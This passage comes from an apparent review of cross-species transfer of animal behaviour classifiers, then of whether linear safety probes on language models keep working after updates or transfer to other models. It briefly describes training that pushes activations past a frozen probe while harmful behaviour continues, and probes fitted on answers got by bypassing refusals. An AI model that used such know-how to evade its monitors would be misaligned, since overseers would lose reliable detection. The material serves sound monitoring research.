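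The evidence on sex is slightly more direct. Male ibex are much larger than females and so differ more from the goats, all of which were female. When the team left out the two males, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 60.2%, but mean F1 barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.49, and mean recall fell from 0.62 to 0.50. The males also wore their collars a year earlier than the females, and keepers had trained them to accept the collars, whereas vets sedated the females. With only two males, it is hard to separate the effect of sex from individual differences. The paper's advice to use separate models for each sex is a sensible precaution but goes beyond this evidence.

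Terrain matters partly because a slope tilts the collar and alters the gait. The goats' paddock had a gradient of 18%, while slopes in the ibex enclosure reached 87%. The team also tried to classify whether an animal was moving uphill, downhill or on the flat. With these extra labels, accuracy from goat to ibex rose to 59.8%, but that figure alone is misleading, since the task was harder and mean F1 fell to 0.27. F1 fell because the random forest had very low precision and recall for movement on slopes.

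The goats had nothing to climb, so a forest fitted on them could not output "climbing", and the team dropped this behaviour from the cross-species test. The omission hardly affects the result, because climbing took up about 1% of the filmed ibex time, but the missing class would matter much more in the mountains. If a wild ibex spent a fifth of its day climbing, accuracy could not exceed 80%, and the activity budget would assign all that time to other behaviours. Corrections for a changed base rate cannot help, because they all require every behaviour on the target to occur on the proxy too.

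Species, body size, terrain and location all differed between Belfast and Sweden. To separate their effects, researchers would need to test goats on rocks or ibex on a flat paddock. All the animals were captive, so the experiment did not test transfer from captive to wild animals, which other researchers have tested in species including beavers.

The most common errors were labelling resting as standing and trotting as walking or running. The first surprised Dickinson and colleagues, since resting is usually easy to identify, and they have no firm explanation for it. The cause may be the angle of the collar. Lying down and standing still both produce little movement, so a classifier has to rely on tilt to distinguish them, and pitch, a measure of tilt, was the most important feature in the random forest trained on goats. If the collar hung at a different angle on an ibex's neck, the boundary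 between resting and standing learned from goats would be wrong for ibex. Recalibrating with a few labelled ibex might then fix the problem, but Dickinson and colleagues did not try this.

### Dogs and wolves

In *Challenges of machine learning model validation using correlated behaviour data*, Ferdinandy, Gerencsér and colleagues (2020) compared how well a behaviour classifier transfers to new individuals and to new species. They put smartwatches in the collars of 21 family dogs and seven tame wolves, and divided the dogs by weight into three groups of seven. Handlers coaxed the animals into eight behaviours: lying, sitting, standing, walking, trotting, running, eating and drinking. The classifier was a support vector machine, which separates two behaviours with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side.

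For each group, Ferdinandy and colleagues trained the classifier on six animals and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until every animal had been tested. Accuracy was 51–60%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A random split of the same data gave much higher accuracy in all four groups. The drop from familiar to new individuals therefore also occurs in animals other than goats and ibex.

Changing species again reduced performance less. Classifiers fitted on a single group of dogs scored 4 to 8 points lower on wolves than a classifier fitted on wolves, which reached 51% on new wolves. The large dogs, which weighed about as much as the wolves, were no better a proxy than the other dogs. A classifier fitted on all 21 dogs reached 49%. This is encouraging for anyone with many tame animals and few wild ones, but the classifier did well partly because 21 dogs provide more variety than six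 wolves. A fair measure of the effect of changing species would need equal numbers of each. The wolf classifier also had an advantage, because the team chose its settings using the same tests that produced the 51%.

The individual errors are more informative than the total. As with the ibex, the classifier could tell the still postures (lying, sitting and standing) from movement but confused them with each other. Ferdinandy and colleagues note that a collar can shift in the fur. Among the gaits, the classifier always erred towards the slower one, and it labelled many wolf runs as trots. The team suggests that the dogs were more enthusiastic about the tasks. If a wolf's run was less vigorous than a dog's but still more vigorous than a wolf's trot, the order of the gaits carried over from dogs to wolves and only the boundary was wrong. The team did not test this by moving the boundary.

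The classifier almost completely failed to recognise eating in the wolves, largely because they were fed differently from the dogs rather than because of anatomy. The dogs ate canned or dry food from bowls, while the wolves tore at large pieces of raw meat on the ground, so the observers' single category of "eating" covered two different sets of movements. Both species drank from water near ground level, and the classifier labelled 99% of the wolves' drinking as either eating or drinking. Feeding the dogs raw meat on the ground would have been an easy way to find out how much of the failure was due to species.

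Ferdinandy and colleagues also show how the choice of measure can conceal a bad classifier. Some animal studies use *threshold accuracy*, which takes the classifier's confidence into account. A wrong label given with low confidence counts as a true negative, and therefore as a success. Suppose a classifier labels 100 windows, all with low confidence, and gets 10 right and 90 wrong. Its threshold accuracy is 90%, though its ordinary accuracy is 10%. The classifiers that the team tuned to maximise threshold accuracy scored well above 80% on that measure, but their ordinary accuracy was often below chance. Withholding uncertain labels can still be useful, and Dickinson and colleagues recommend it for unobserved animals, but it is a mistake to count the withheld labels as correct.

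### One dog and seven other species

In a 2013 experiment, researchers tested a classifier built from one dog's movements on a much wider range of animals. The dog, a trained spaniel–poodle cross, walked, ran, sat, stood and lay down on command for a minute each, with an accelerometer taped to the back of its neck. The researchers fitted a support vector machine to these recordings and applied it to a dingo, a cheetah, a badger, a tiger, a wombat, a kangaroo and an echidna. They also tried an alligator but could not score the results because they couldn't tell by eye whether the animal was standing, sitting or lying down.

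Performance was above 95% for the dog's own species, above 90% for the cheetah and between 80% and 90% for the tiger, badger and wombat. It was poor for the kangaroo and the echidna. The researchers compared these scores with the ratio of each animal's spine length to its spine's height above the ground. The ratio was 2.25 for the dog, 2.51 for the cheetah and above 7 for the echidna and the kangaroo. Performance fell roughly linearly as the ratio rose, and the ratio accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy between species. The researchers recommend proxies whose ratio is within a factor of two of the target's.

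These much higher scores are not comparable with the 49–55% for wolves and ibex, because the experiment measured accuracy separately for each behaviour, as a yes-or-no question, and averaged the results. "Not walking" is the right answer for most windows, so random guessing among five equally common behaviours would score 68%. The fitted line puts the kangaroo at about 75% for accuracy but only about 54% for recall. The behaviours were also few and distinct. The person who checked the labels could see the classifier's answer while watching the video, which may have influenced doubtful cases.

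The body-ratio rule rests on very few animals, although researchers can apply it before collecting any data. Each species was represented by one individual, so researchers can't separate the effect of species on a low score from the effect of the individual. Ferdinandy and colleagues found that transferring a classifier between individuals lowered performance by more than the difference between several of these species. The kangaroo and the echidna, whose low scores strongly influence the slope of the line, also move in ways that a ratio of two lengths doesn't capture. The rule seems reasonable for ruling out bad proxies, but it is weak evidence that a proxy with the right ratio will work.

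### Swapping thresholds between turtles

Most of these experiments report only whether the final label was right, which does not separate errors in ranking from errors in the threshold. One exception is *Developing a classification system to assign activity states to two species* (Auge, Blouin-Demers and Murray, 2022), a study of two freshwater turtles. Its classifier is simple enough that the effect of each threshold is visible. It adds up the second-to-second changes in a turtle's acceleration over ten seconds and labels the turtle as moving if the total exceeds a threshold, with separate thresholds for land and water.

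Auge and colleagues fitted loggers to wild Blanding's and Painted turtles in Ottawa and filmed eight Blanding's turtles and nine Painted turtles. They chose thresholds for each species, then applied them to the other species.

| Turtle labelled | Habitat | Own threshold | Accuracy | Borrowed threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanding's | Land | 0.6 | 99.3% | 0.3 | 99.4% |
| Blanding's | Water | 1.3 | 83.9% | 1.4 | 85.2% |
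| Painted | Land | 0.3 | 96.5% | 0.6 | 97.9% |
| Painted | Water | 1.4 | 91.8% | 1.3 | 91.0% |

The borrowed thresholds did as well as the original ones, even on land, where one threshold was double the other. This was because few windows scored between 0.3 and 0.6. Raising the threshold for Painted turtles changed the label of only 17 of the 1,136 windows in which a turtle sat still on land, and all 17 changes were corrections. A threshold can change a lot without harming accuracy if it stays within a gap between the two classes' scores. The earlier example of a probe with two overlapping normal curves had no such gap, and a shift of half a standard deviation more than doubled the false-positive rate.

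The full classifier also uses a water sensor to determine whether the turtle is on land or in water, which gives four possible labels. With thresholds borrowed from the other species, its accuracy was 93% on Blanding's turtles and 78% on Painted turtles. With each species' own thresholds, the figures were 92% and 77%, so transfer did not cause the gap between the species. The gap comes from the water sensor, which sits closer to the ground on Painted turtles because their shells are flatter. The classifier labelled 233 of their 1,136 windows of sitting still on land as sitting still in water. Reporting a cross-species result without the target's own result risks blaming the proxy for a problem on the target.

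About 85% of the Painted turtle test windows showed a turtle sitting still on land, so always giving that answer would have beaten the full classifier's 78%. Auge and colleagues also split their windows at random, with the same turtles in training and testing. This somewhat inflates the results, though less for a pair of thresholds than for a forest of 500 trees, which has far more capacity to memorise individual animals.

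In the same study, the error rates measured on video can't have held for the rest of the recordings, although the species and the loggers were the same. On the test videos, the full classifier with its own thresholds recognised only 40% of the windows in which a Blanding's turtle was still in water, and it gave that label to no other windows. At those rates, it could assign at most 40% of a turtle's time to sitting still in water, even if the turtle did nothing else. Yet the figure in the activity budgets for free-living Blanding's turtles was 84%. A likely reason is that filming stopped when a turtle disappeared into deep or densely vegetated water, so the videos would contain too much shallow water, where the sensor may stay dry.

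Differences in equipment can matter more than differences in species. In preliminary trials, Auge and colleagues found that switching to a logger from another manufacturer, or even to another model from the same manufacturer, changed the activity classification by more than 10%. They advise using a classifier on another species only after testing it, and only with comparable devices in the same position.

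### Fine-tuning on the target

Frozen transfer did much worse between two species of sea turtle. Jeantet, Zondo and colleagues applied a neural network trained on green turtles in Martinique to six hawksbill turtles around the same island (*Automatic identification of the endangered hawksbill sea turtle behavior using deep learning*, 2024). Both species carried the same kind of logger, and observers used the same seven labels, including swimming, resting, feeding and breathing. The network had an F1 of 81% on green turtles that were absent from its training data, but only 41% on the hawksbills.

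Here the change of individual can't explain the loss, because both tests used new animals. A network trained from scratch on just three hawksbills reached 69% on two others, so the hawksbill data could support a better result. Changing species therefore doesn't always cause as small a loss as it did in the goat experiment. One possible reason for the larger loss is that the network was trained on few examples of feeding, which made up 55% of the labelled hawksbill recordings but under 3% of the green turtle recordings. The study doesn't establish how much of the loss this explains.

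Jeantet and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the network, which means they continued its training on labelled data from the target. This raised F1 to 77%, eight points above the network trained on hawksbills alone, and reduced the standard deviation of F1 over 20 repetitions from 2.8 points to 0.35. The network's estimates of how the two test turtles divided their time moved closer to the video record, though it still labelled some feeding as resting, perhaps because a chewing turtle hardly moves.

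Fine-tuning still requires labelled data from the target species. The proxy reduces the number of labels needed, which is valuable for an endangered animal that is hard to catch, but a researcher with no labelled hawksbills can only use the frozen network, which scored 41%. The gain from fine-tuning was also measured on just two test turtles. Repeating the training 20 times shows how much the result depends on the random starting point, but not how much it would vary with other turtles.

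The team retrained only parts of the network and could then see which parts had failed to transfer. The first half, the encoder, turns the raw signal into features, and the second half, the decoder, turns those features into a label for each moment.

| What the team retrained on hawksbills | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen transfer, tested on six turtles) | 41% |
| Last layer only | 47% |
| Decoder only | 53% |
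| Encoder only | 77% |
| Everything | 77% |

Retraining the last layer of the green turtle network recovered only about 6 points, while retraining the encoder recovered nearly all of the lost performance. If only the network's decision boundaries had been wrong, retraining the last layer should have recovered most of the loss. The problem was therefore in the features the network extracted, and recalibration would probably have achieved little for this pair of species.

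The team also fine-tuned a network first trained to recognise walking, sitting and lying in people wearing a smartphone at the waist. It reached 73%, four points above the network trained on hawksbills alone. The team infers that even a very different species is a useful starting point. That may be right, but the human network also had 23 convolutional layers instead of 15 and did not use the pressure sensor. The team reports no version of this network trained from scratch on hawksbills, so it is uncertain how much the human data helped.

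### Pooling several species

Some researchers have recently fitted a single classifier to several species at once, hoping it will learn what they have in common. Lefèvre, Sypherd and Briefer (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms can predict emotional valence across ungulate vocalizations*, did this for the calls of cows, sheep, goats, pigs, wild boars, horses and Przewalski's horses. They judged valence, which is whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, from the animal's behaviour and its situation, such as whether it was isolated or with companions. They measured features such as duration and pitch in 3,181 calls and fitted a series of decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of those before it.

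The classifier was right for 89.5% of the test calls, but always answering "negative" would have been right for about 81% of them. The *balanced accuracy*, which averages the success rates on positive and negative calls, is more informative. It was 83.9%, the average of 75.0% on positive calls and 92.8% on negative ones. The test animals were new, but all seven species had contributed training data, so the result is not evidence that the classifier would work on an eighth species. It does support the idea that calls of pleasant and unpleasant emotion differ in similar ways across these seven. For example, positive calls tended to be shorter and to vary less in pitch.

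Lefèvre and colleagues put every feature on a common scale within each species, which probably helped because it removes constant differences between species, such as the difference in pitch between pigs and horses. The scaling needs only a set of calls without emotional labels, so a researcher could do the same for a new target species. However, it makes the test easier than frozen transfer, and it depends on the species having a similar mix of positive and negative calls, since a species recorded mostly in distress would have a shifted average. The team also chose its split between training and test animals partly because it gave a high F1, which tends to overstate how well the classifier will do on other animals.

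*AccelerometerBehavior* (Smiley, Rankins and colleagues, 2025) is a package of ready-made random forest classifiers trained on 175 hours of observations of 63 bighorn sheep, moose and mule deer. The classifiers use movement data averaged over five minutes and distinguish only stationary, foraging and travelling animals. A pooled "ungulate" model, intended for species without labelled data, had an accuracy of 90% and an AUC of 0.95.

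That AUC is one of the few measures of ranking in this literature, but it doesn't measure performance on a new species. Smiley and colleagues validated their models by leaving out one animal at a time, so the training data still included other members of its species. Leaving out each species in turn (moose, sheep and deer) would have tested the use they recommend.

The team did run one small check between species. Because it had recorded too few instances of travelling in its two captive mule deer, it took GPS records of wild deer moving at 2.5 km/h or more and assumed that they were travelling. The moose model classified 91% of those periods as travelling, which suggests that fast, sustained movement looks alike in the two species. But the check measured only recall, for the easiest of the three states and against presumed labels. A model that labelled every period as travelling would have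 scored 100%. Without a false-positive rate on deer that were feeding or resting, the check can't show how many of the moose model's "travelling" labels are right.

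## Experiments that reuse a probe after the model has been updated

The closest proxy for a language model is an earlier version of the same model. Both versions usually have the same layers, with the same number of activations in each, so a probe fitted on the old version can be applied to the new one without conversion. Experimenters can also run the same labelled prompts through both versions and compare the original probe with one fitted on the new version.

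Developers update models in several ways. *Quantisation* stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run. Another way is fine-tuning, or further training. *LoRA* is a cheap form of it that leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a correction to it,

W′ = W + BA,

where B has only a few columns and A equally few rows. With 16 of each (a "rank" of 16), correcting a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights means learning 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can keep this correction, the *adapter*, separate or merge it into W. *QLoRA* trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. *Distillation*, as the word is used here, fine-tunes a model on text from a stronger one.

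### Twelve updates and four monitors

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how well frozen probes work after such updates. The probes read two small chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and served as four monitors:

- *Harmfulness*: whether a prompt is harmful.
- *Personal data*: whether a text contains concrete personal details.
- *High stakes*: whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation. Duan generated these prompts from templates.
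- *Refusal-compliance*: whether a prompt from XSTest is unsafe. XSTest is the set of paired safe and unsafe prompts that Tsatsos also uses. Despite the monitor's name, the label records what a model should refuse and not what it did.

The twelve updates were five kinds of quantisation, three rank-16 LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter. Duan trained the LoRA adapters on general instructions, refusals and removing personal data from text, and the QLoRA adapter on refusals. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan fitted five probes per layer, each on a different sample of the training data. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and sample is a "cell". The design had 2,880 cells, but Duan could run only 2,520 because there were no public versions of Gemma for three of the quantisation methods.

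| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is very large in both models. Nearly the same cells fail whether or not the adapter is merged, which suggests that the failures come from the change in weights rather than from how the developer runs the adapter.

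The 2,520 cells are far from independent, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be with that many independent results. For instance, all 240 QLoRA cells come from applying many similar probes to one adapter per model. The evidence is weak for Duan's claim that QLoRA is the most damaging update. QLoRA's median loss is about 0.02 larger than LoRA's, but retraining a refusal LoRA adapter with different random seeds moved the median by up to 0.024. The LoRA figures also average over three kinds of training data, while the QLoRA figure covers only one.

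The monitors differed even more than the kinds of fine-tuning did.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Median change in recall at 5% false positives | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% |
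| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% |
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% |

A third of the cells behind each row are quantisation cells, which rarely fail. Among the fine-tuned cells alone, Duan's counts imply that at least 82% of the personal-data probes lost 0.05 or more, compared with at most 12% of the refusal-compliance probes.

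Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-data monitor is so fragile. Some of the adapters were trained to rewrite text containing personal data, so they may have changed the activations that the monitor reads. Such narrow features may also lie in directions along which activations vary little, which would make them easy to displace. The first reason can't apply to every monitor, because adapters trained on refusals left the refusal-compliance monitor mostly intact.

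Part of the difference probably comes from the AUC scale. The lower a monitor's starting AUC, the larger its share of large falls. Suppose the scores of positive and negative cases are both normally distributed, and an update reduces the distance between their averages by a fifth. An AUC of 0.993 then falls to about 0.975, which doesn't count as a large fall, while an AUC of 0.848 falls to about 0.794, which does. A monitor that starts out weak will therefore look more fragile than a strong one even if the update shifts its activations no further.

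Losses in recall matter more than losses in AUC to someone who runs a monitor, because false alarms usually have to be rare. The high-stakes monitor typically lost only 0.014 of AUC, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points. These figures are rough because Duan tested on 30% of at most 1,000 prompts. That leaves at most about 150 negative cases, so a 1% rate allows only one false alarm. Analysts also normally choose a new threshold for each model when they compute this kind of recall, so it measures how well the monitor ranks the highest-scoring cases. The old threshold could perform worse on the updated model.

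### Drift and erasure

A frozen probe can fail because the layer no longer contains the information, or because the information now lies in a different direction. To find out which, Duan fitted new probes to the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information had mostly *drifted* to a different direction rather than disappeared from the layer.

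Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same thing in small models trained on texts generated from templates. Probes fitted during training performed close to chance 1,500 steps later, though the information was still fully recoverable. Dingeto also produced a case of real *erasure*. One network described a model's activations in words, and a second network tried to reconstruct the activations from the description. When Dingeto trained the model to bring its activations closer to the reconstruction, details missing from the reconstruction disappeared from the activations. Newly fitted probes then lost accuracy too, so adjusting the old probe could not have helped.

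Developers may also use a probe's score as a training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training a model against a frozen probe moves the activations across the probe's boundary while the unwanted behaviour continues. The probe then scores harmful cases as safe, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no particular tendency to push them towards the safe side.

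### Realigning a probe without labels

If the information has drifted, it may be possible to map the new activations back to where the old probe expects them. Duan's method needs access to both versions of the model but no labels:

1. Collect a set of prompts, separate from those used to test the probe.
2. Run every prompt through the old model and the new one, and record the activations at the probe's layer. Each prompt gives a pair, φ(x) from the old model and φ′(x) from the new one.
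3. Fit a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible. A common way to do this is to minimise the sum of |Aφ′(x) − φ(x)|² over all the prompts.
4. For each prompt that needs monitoring, run the new model, multiply its activations by A and give the result to the unchanged probe.

Labels aren't necessary because the old probe's weights already contain what the labels taught it. The pairs only have to show where each old direction has gone. For a linear probe, the result is the same as a new set of weights:

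w · (Aφ′(x)) + b = (Aᵀw) · φ′(x) + b.

For example, a model might have only two activations per prompt, averaging (2, 0) for harmful prompts and (0, 0) for harmless ones. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives the two groups average scores of 2 and 0. If an update rotates the activations by 90° so that harmful prompts average (0, 2), the old probe gives both groups an average score of 0. The fitted matrix rotates the activations back, which restores the average scores to 2 and 0. This is equivalent to changing the probe's weights to (0, 1).

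Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, of which 105 had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111. The criterion was lenient, requiring only that a probe recover half the lost AUC or return to an AUC above 0.70, but typical results were much better than that. For the personal-data monitor, the updates had lowered AUC by 0.13 to 0.15, and the best realigned probes scored 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Random rotations and matrices fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the improvement depends on pairing the same prompt before and after the update.

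In Dingeto's experiments, an *affine* map (a matrix plus a constant vector) fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the old probes in all nine cases. In the three cases that Dingeto examined further, a pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss. Nearly complete recovery also required stretching or shearing the activations along 16 to 64 directions. Describing an update as a rotation is therefore a simplification, at least for these small models.

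Both sets of results are about how well the repaired probes discriminate. An affine map can also remove a constant offset in the scores, which would help restore an old threshold. But the predictions of a least-squares fit vary less than the activations they approximate, so realigned scores may bunch towards the middle and fewer cases may pass a high threshold. Duan's criterion for a repair would not detect this.

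Realignment also saves less labelling than it first appears to, because all four of Duan's monitors use labels that describe the text and don't depend on the model. A developer who has kept the original labelled prompts can run them through the new model and fit a new probe without labelling anything. Realignment is more useful if those prompts are no longer available, or if the labels describe the model's own behaviour, such as whether it lied, and would have to be collected again.

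### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict the change in AUC before testing the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the layer, the probe's performance on the old model and the geometry of the old activations, including how far apart the two classes lay. Duan compared the best predictor with the best of eight lookup tables, which predict the average change seen in similar cells.

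When Duan left a whole family of updates out of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the lookup table. For an unseen model the two were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.64. A team with time to recheck 30% of the probes would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large falls by following the predicted ranking than by using a simpler method.

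The result for unseen families probably overstates how well the predictor generalises. Separate and merged LoRA adapters behave almost identically, so when Duan left one of them out, the predictor could still learn from the other. The need for prediction also depends on how hard the probes are to repair. A single matrix can realign every probe at a given layer, so a team that has both versions of the model could realign all its probes after each update and then test them. Duan recommends prediction only for deciding which probes to check first.

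### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos studied much heavier updates and found much smaller losses. The four base models, which were trained only to continue text, were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each had two successors, one that DeepSeek distilled using 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, and one that the base model's developer fine-tuned to follow instructions in a chat.

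Tsatsos sorted the XSTest prompts into eight groups by the alarming words they share, and always tested a probe on a group it had not been trained on. The table gives the average AUC over the eight groups. The rotation is the angle between the old and new *safety directions*, which run from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
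|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
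| Qwen-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027. Some of the gains arose because the successors were slightly easier to read than the base models. The frozen probe was always worse than a probe fitted on the successor itself, by 0.006 to 0.033. That difference better measures what an auditor loses by keeping the old probe, and it is still small.

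With 450 prompts, Tsatsos can't rule out somewhat larger losses. For the distilled version of Math-7B, the 95% interval for the change extends down to −0.045, and the true uncertainty is greater because the eight tests share most of their training data. But the results were similar when Tsatsos trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, which contains 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful. AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

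An earlier experiment suggests the same. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) fitted linear probes on three base models to predict their answers to questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country. They then applied the probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with answers they obtained by getting round the refusals. The base-model probes often did about as well as probes fitted on the chat versions, but were considerably worse in some cases, especially for politicians and invented names. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that probes "sometimes" transfer. They measured the correlation between predicted and actual answers, which does not measure calibration.

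### Rotation and accuracy

Earlier, a simple model predicted that a probe keeps a share cos θ of the gap between the two classes when the class direction turns by an angle θ. Tsatsos tested this by converting each AUC into a separation, the distance between the average scores divided by their spread. If both sets of scores follow normal curves with the same spread,

separation = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For the distilled Llama model, the successor's own probe has an AUC of 0.930 and a separation of 2.09, and the frozen probe has an AUC of 0.897 and a separation of 1.79. The frozen probe therefore keeps about 86% of the separation, or 88% when Tsatsos works out the share for each group of prompts and averages. A rotation of 35.1° predicts 82%.

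The frozen probes kept a larger share than predicted on all four distilled models, 88–98% where the angles implied 82–86%. One explanation is that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights and so didn't affect its scores. For the chat models, the prediction was sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory, which is reasonable with only four model families.

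The angle also predicted the change in AUC poorly. The four largest rotations, all from distillation except the chat version of Math-7B, came with AUC changes close to zero. Tsatsos then measured 38 other directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Distillation rotated most of them by a similar amount, so a rotation of 30–35° seems to be a general effect of distilling these models. An angle of that size doesn't by itself show that a safety probe has failed.

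### What the probe adds to the words

A probe that transfers well may still be detecting little more than alarming words. To test this, Tsatsos trained a *text-only baseline*, a logistic regression that uses how often each short sequence of characters occurs in the prompt, without the model's activations. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.728, compared with 0.878–0.931 for the probes on the base models, so the probes were detecting more than vocabulary.

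On OR-Bench the probes' advantage was smaller. The baseline reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669–0.840. For Llama-8B the difference was only 0.03, which is within the margin of error. At the default threshold of a 0.5 estimated probability of "unsafe", the probes on the base models flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29–42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't, so they partly detect the appearance of harm.

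On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of these harmless prompts, although their AUC had hardly changed. The probes' ranking of prompts carried over better than their thresholds did.

The baseline text classifier is also a useful alternative after an update, because it doesn't use the model's activations and so can't become out of date when they change. A frozen probe is worth keeping only if it still beats the text classifier on the updated model, and comparing the probe with its own past performance doesn't show whether it does.

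### Reconciling the results

Duan concludes that fine-tuning should always trigger a recheck of the probes, while Tsatsos concludes that auditors can reuse a probe after distillation or instruction tuning in these families. Both papers are single-author preprints, from June and October 2026. Their results agree fairly well on XSTest, the only prompt set they share. The AUC of Duan's refusal-compliance monitor fell by a median of 0.005 and never dropped below 0.70. Most of the large drops Duan found were in monitors that Tsatsos didn't test, especially the one for personal data.

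Other differences in method could matter. Duan's probes used only the last token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text. Duan counted failures at six fixed layers, whether or not probes worked well there, whereas Tsatsos chose a layer that worked well on the base model. The updates were also different, since Duan fine-tuned chat models further and Tsatsos went from base models to the finished models trained from them.

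Tsatsos's averages also hide some large losses. With a fixed layer, the frozen probe on the distilled Llama model lost an average of only 0.019 of AUC across the eight tests, but it lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Two of the eight tests would count as large falls by Duan's criterion.

A third experiment makes the agreement on XSTest less certain. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals and tested frozen XSTest probes at six layers. The average AUC fell by 0.08–0.10 on the 3B model and by 0.05–0.08 on the 7B model, which Duan had also used. In Duan's repair experiment, the median loss for XSTest probes was at most 0.01. Averages are more sensitive than medians to a few bad layers, and the training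 examples differed, but it isn't clear that these differences explain such a large gap.

Bakker and Louizos agree with Duan that quantisation is much less harmful. The loss was under 0.005 on the 7B model and 0.02–0.04 on the 3B model. They don't find QLoRA consistently worse than LoRA, which is further reason to doubt that part of Duan's ranking. A probe that describes each activation by its distances from a fixed set of example prompts degraded less than the standard probes when it drew on several layers at once.

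## Experiments that move a probe to a different model

An updated model keeps its predecessor's layers and most of its representation. Two models trained from scratch by different companies share neither, so a probe trained on one needs some kind of translation before it can be used on the other.

### Why a copied probe fails

Models often differ in width. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer and Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048, so a probe fitted on the Llama model has twice as many weights as the Qwen model has activations in a layer. Even when two models have the same width, their activations don't correspond one to one, because training starts from random weights and nothing makes the 700th activation in one model represent the same thing as the 700th in the other.

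Bakker and Louizos copied linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. They fitted the probes on the activations just before a model answered a multiple-choice question. Some probes predicted which option the model would choose, and others which option was correct. Across six models, such probes had an average AUC of 0.966 on the model they were fitted on. Probes copied in either direction between Llama and Mistral averaged 0.480, which is no better than guessing. Copied probes for unsafe replies averaged 0.497.

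This is expected from the geometry described earlier, because two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a copied probe keeps almost none of the gap between the classes. Some copied probes still had AUCs far from 0.5. One had an AUC of 0.196, meaning that it ranked most pairs the wrong way round. The best averaged 0.695, with a standard error of 0.17 over three repetitions. A single success with a copied probe is therefore weak evidence that two models share their axes.

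### Learning a map between two models

One remedy is to learn how the activations of one model correspond to those of the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for a smaller model A and a larger model B from the same family:

1. Run the same text through both models and record the activations at one layer of each. Chen and colleagues fixed the layer in A and chose the layer in B whose activations correlated best with it.
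2. Fit two affine maps, T↑ from A's activations to B's and T↓ from B's to A's.
3. Choose both maps together to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over the text:

 |T↑(h_A) − h_B|² + |T↓(h_B) − h_A|² + α|T↓(T↑(h_A)) − h_A|² + α|T↑(T↓(h_B)) − h_B|².

4. To use A's probe on B, take an activation from B, apply T↓ and give the result to the unchanged probe.

The first two terms of the sum make each map accurate, and the last two, weighted by α, make a round trip through both maps end close to where it began. Like Duan's method for updated models, this one needs no labels. The matrices don't have to be square, so the two models can differ in width.

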